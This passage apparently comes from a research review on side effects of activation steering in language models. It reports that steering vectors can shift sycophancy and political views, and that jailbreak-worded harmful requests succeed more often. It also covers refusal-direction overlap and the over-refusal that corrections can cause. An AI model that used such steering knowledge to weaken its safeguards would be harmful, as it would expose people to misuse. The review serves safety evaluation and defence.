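The side effect of vector $i$ on behaviour $j$ is roughly $a_i b_j$, where $a_i$ is how much the vector makes the model elaborate and $b_j$ is how much the behaviour benefits from elaboration. This single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the side effects of all three models. Vectors that make the model elaborate more tend to increase initiative, examples and step-by-step explanations, and to reduce brief answers and punchy writing.

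The pattern remained when Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for reply length, so it isn't only due to longer replies scoring higher. It also isn't a general feature of how the judge scores text, because the main pattern in unsteered replies explained only about 10% of the variance.

A value vector could easily have the same effect. For example, replies that express care may be more detailed than replies that don't, and the care vector would then make a model elaborate on any subject. A longer reply has more room to mention several values. This may explain some of the gain in VIAS, where the judge checked whether a reply addressed every value on a list. Comparing the lengths of steered and unsteered replies would be an easy first check.

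About half of the significant side effects came mostly from something other than elaboration. This was true of most effects on safety-related behaviours in the Gemma models, but elaboration explained more of those effects in Qwen.

#### Why a similarity score can't predict every direction

On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. A thorough answer probably includes its caveats, while a model steered to stress its doubts may stop there. Ong and colleagues found 39, 95 and 53 pairs of values with opposite effects like these in the three models, or 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions. Nearly all of these opposite effects held up in further tests.

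Cosine similarity must fail on one half of every such pair. It gives the same number whichever vector comes first, so it predicts the same direction for both effects:

| | Measured (invented) | Prediction from a similarity of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Steer thoroughness, measure admitting uncertainty | +0.3 | rise |
| Steer admitting uncertainty, measure thoroughness | −0.2 | rise |

Any other symmetric score has the same problem, including the comparisons of activation vectors that Liu and colleagues used to predict the side effects of fine-tuning. But if 18% to 26% of pairs have opposite effects, a symmetric score that was otherwise perfect would still predict the direction of 87% to 91% of all effects correctly. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. Symmetry therefore does not explain most of cosine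 similarity's failure.

#### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues wanted to predict side effects from the unsteered model alone. Their method treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently, and it needs between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies, compared with about 128,000 steered ones for the full measurements. It has three steps:

1. For each behaviour $j$, they train a linear probe $r_j$, a vector that estimates the behaviour's score from the activations at a later layer.
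2. They fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the layer where steering takes place.
3. They pass the steering vector $v_i$ through the matrix and compare the result with the probe:

$$\text{forecast}_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j.$$

A positive forecast means that steering towards $i$ should strengthen $j$. For example, let the vector for thoroughness be (1, 0) and the vector for admitting uncertainty be (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that $W$ keeps the first number and adds it to the second, which turns the vectors into (1, 1) and (0.6, 1.4). If the probe for thoroughness is (2, −1) and the probe for uncertainty is (−1, 2), the forecasts are:

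- Steering towards thoroughness changes uncertainty by −1 + 2 = 1.
- Steering towards uncertainty changes thoroughness by 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2.

The forecasts can differ in sign because each uses one behaviour's steering vector and the other's probe. Without the matrix, they would be −1 and 0.4, both with the wrong sign.

For the test, the researchers left out one behaviour at a time and looked at the 10% of forecasts with the largest predicted effects.

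| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast gives the right direction | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Cosine similarity gives the right direction | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Share of the largest side effects that the forecast flags | 19% | 23% | 18% |

The forecasts predict direction better than always guessing the more common one, which would be right in 50% to 58% of cases. But plain cosine similarity does nearly as well on direction, and the differences between the two methods are not statistically significant. The forecasts have a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of a vector, where their correlation with the measurements is 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. They also work for behaviours that have no reliable steering vector, which cosine similarity can't cover.

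The method's forecast is poor at identifying the largest side effects. Some behaviours change a lot whichever steering vector is used, and a list of them identifies large side effects better than the forecast does. Making the list requires steering experiments, but a developer who works with one model for a long time could reuse it. When the forecast does identify one of the largest effects, it gets the direction right at least 90% of the time.

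These figures all depend on the judge model. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with it, but agreement with a person was much less consistent. One of the researchers rated replies for 15 important behaviours, starting from a language model's draft ratings, and met the team's standard for agreement on only four. The list of behaviours also consists mainly of assistant habits, so it doesn't show how many other Schwartz values change when a model is steered towards one of them.

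### Sycophancy, morality and political views

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects that matter for safety. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to reduce false statements, to reduce social bias or, as a test of robustness, to stop refusing. They compared five steering methods and measured the effects in nine areas, using 18 datasets. None of the targets is a value in the sense used here, but several of the side effects are close to one.

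They summarise the side effects of a vector as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}(y'_d - y_d)^2},$$

where $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering, and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the target area. Changes of +10, −10 and 0 points give 8.2, so improvements count as side effects too. That is the right measure for someone who wants to change one thing only, but a high figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse.

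Side effects on reasoning scores were below 2% in every case. The largest side effects were on social behaviours, such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations, and on judgements about morality and politics. These exceeded 10% in Llama and were about 5% in the other two models. A developer who tests a steered model only on knowledge and reasoning would therefore miss the largest side effects.

The direction of a side effect often depended on the model. Steering against statements that contradict a text the user supplied moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across all settings, the political shifts ranged between 25% to the right and 28% to the left. Suppressing refusals sharply worsened Llama's moral judgements but hardly affected Qwen's. Different methods with the same target could also have opposite side effects in the same model.

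Siu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce side effects. The first discards any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. The second, much like the gate in ConVA, adds the vector only when the activations on a prompt resemble those on the prompts it was made for. This usually reduced side effects while weakening the effect on the target little or not at all. It worked badly for bias because prompts about bias look much like ordinary requests, so the vector was often added when it shouldn't have been. Even with the gate, steering Llama against false statements made it more biased and led it to refuse fewer harmful requests.

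### Does similarity to the refusal direction predict the damage?

The side effect researchers worry about most is a loss of refusals, since a vector made for a harmless purpose could weaken a model's main protection against misuse. Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested this on six models with 3 to 32 billion weights in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026). They used contrastive activation addition to make vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness, then counted how often the steered models complied with 100 harmful requests.

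Some vectors made the models comply with requests more often and others made them refuse more often, and the effect was hard to predict from the trait's name. When requests were worded plainly, compliance typically changed by less than 15 percentage points. When they were worded to bypass the model's safety training, compliance rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50.

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to overlap with the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. A vector that points partly against this direction should weaken refusals. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction correlated with its effect on compliance at −0.92 to −0.95. In the smallest model, the correlation was close to zero.

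Ong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their three models, a vector's similarity to the refusal vector correlated at −0.22 to −0.11 with its measured effect on refusals. If overlap explained the effect, the correlation would be clearly positive. They warn that low similarity is not evidence that a vector is safe.

Differences between the experiments could explain much of this. Li and colleagues used overtly harmful requests, many of them worded to defeat refusals, and, judging by their reported significance levels, only about nine vectors per model. Ong and colleagues used about 50 vectors per model, but most of their prompts give a model no reason to refuse, and the rest are borderline cases. They also made their refusal vector from prompts that encourage or suppress refusing, instead of from harmful and harmless requests. Similarity may predict the damage when a model is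 under pressure to comply but be a poor predictor of how cautious it is in ordinary use. Settling the question would require measuring both sets of vectors on both sets of prompts.

A strong correlation also doesn't show that the overlap causes the damage. Li and colleagues tested this by removing from each vector its component along the refusal direction. If the overlap were the main cause, most of the effect on compliance should have disappeared, but it shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the larger models. The removal may miss other directions that also control refusals, or later layers may recreate the component. Either way, developers can't assume that removing the refusal direction makes a vector safe.

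### Removing a learned component

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore search for the harmful component instead of assuming that it lies along the refusal direction. They replace the vector $v$ with

$$v^* = v - (b \cdot v)\,b,$$

where $b$ is a direction of length 1 that an optimisation procedure adjusts. The procedure tries to make the steered model at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as the unsteered one. It also has to keep the model's other output close to what the original vector produces, and it must not increase refusals of harmless requests.

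They tried this with vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests, averaged over the three vectors and seven test conditions. Most of the conditions use wording meant to defeat refusals.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
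| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned component removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction undid less than half of the damage in Qwen2.5 14B and about an eighth in the other two models. Removing the learned component brought all three models back to about their original level or below it. The corrected vectors kept an average of 88% of the intended effect in Qwen2.5 14B and slightly over 100% in the other two. The correction also worked in test conditions that the optimisation hadn't used.

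In Llama, both adding and subtracting the original vectors could weaken refusals. This is hard to reconcile with the overlap explanation, because reversing a vector also reverses its similarity to the refusal direction, so one of the two operations should have made the model refuse more.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a vector is largely separate from the useful part, but the formula allows another explanation. Suppose $v$ is (1, 0) and $b$ is (0.8, 0.6). Then $b \cdot v$ is 0.8, and the corrected vector is (0.36, −0.48), which has a sizeable negative component along the second axis, where the original had none. If that component makes the model refuse, the procedure has added a new push towards refusal as well as removing something harmful. The optimisation rewards this, and it would explain why both Qwen models complied less often than they did without steering. This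 may not matter to a developer who only wants the model to keep refusing, but it weakens the evidence that the two parts were separate to begin with.

The optimisation needs its limits to prevent excessive refusals. On borderline but harmless questions, the corrected vectors caused up to 4.2 percentage points more refusals than the original ones. Without the limit on such refusals, they rose by 13 points for one vector in Llama. Without the requirement to preserve the intended effect as well, they rose by 50 points, and the model was safe mainly because it refused so much.

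The correction requires a separate optimisation for each vector and model, which removes some of steering's speed advantage. It also protects only refusals, so a corrected vector could still make a model more sycophantic or shift its political views. Developers would have to test for each of these separately.
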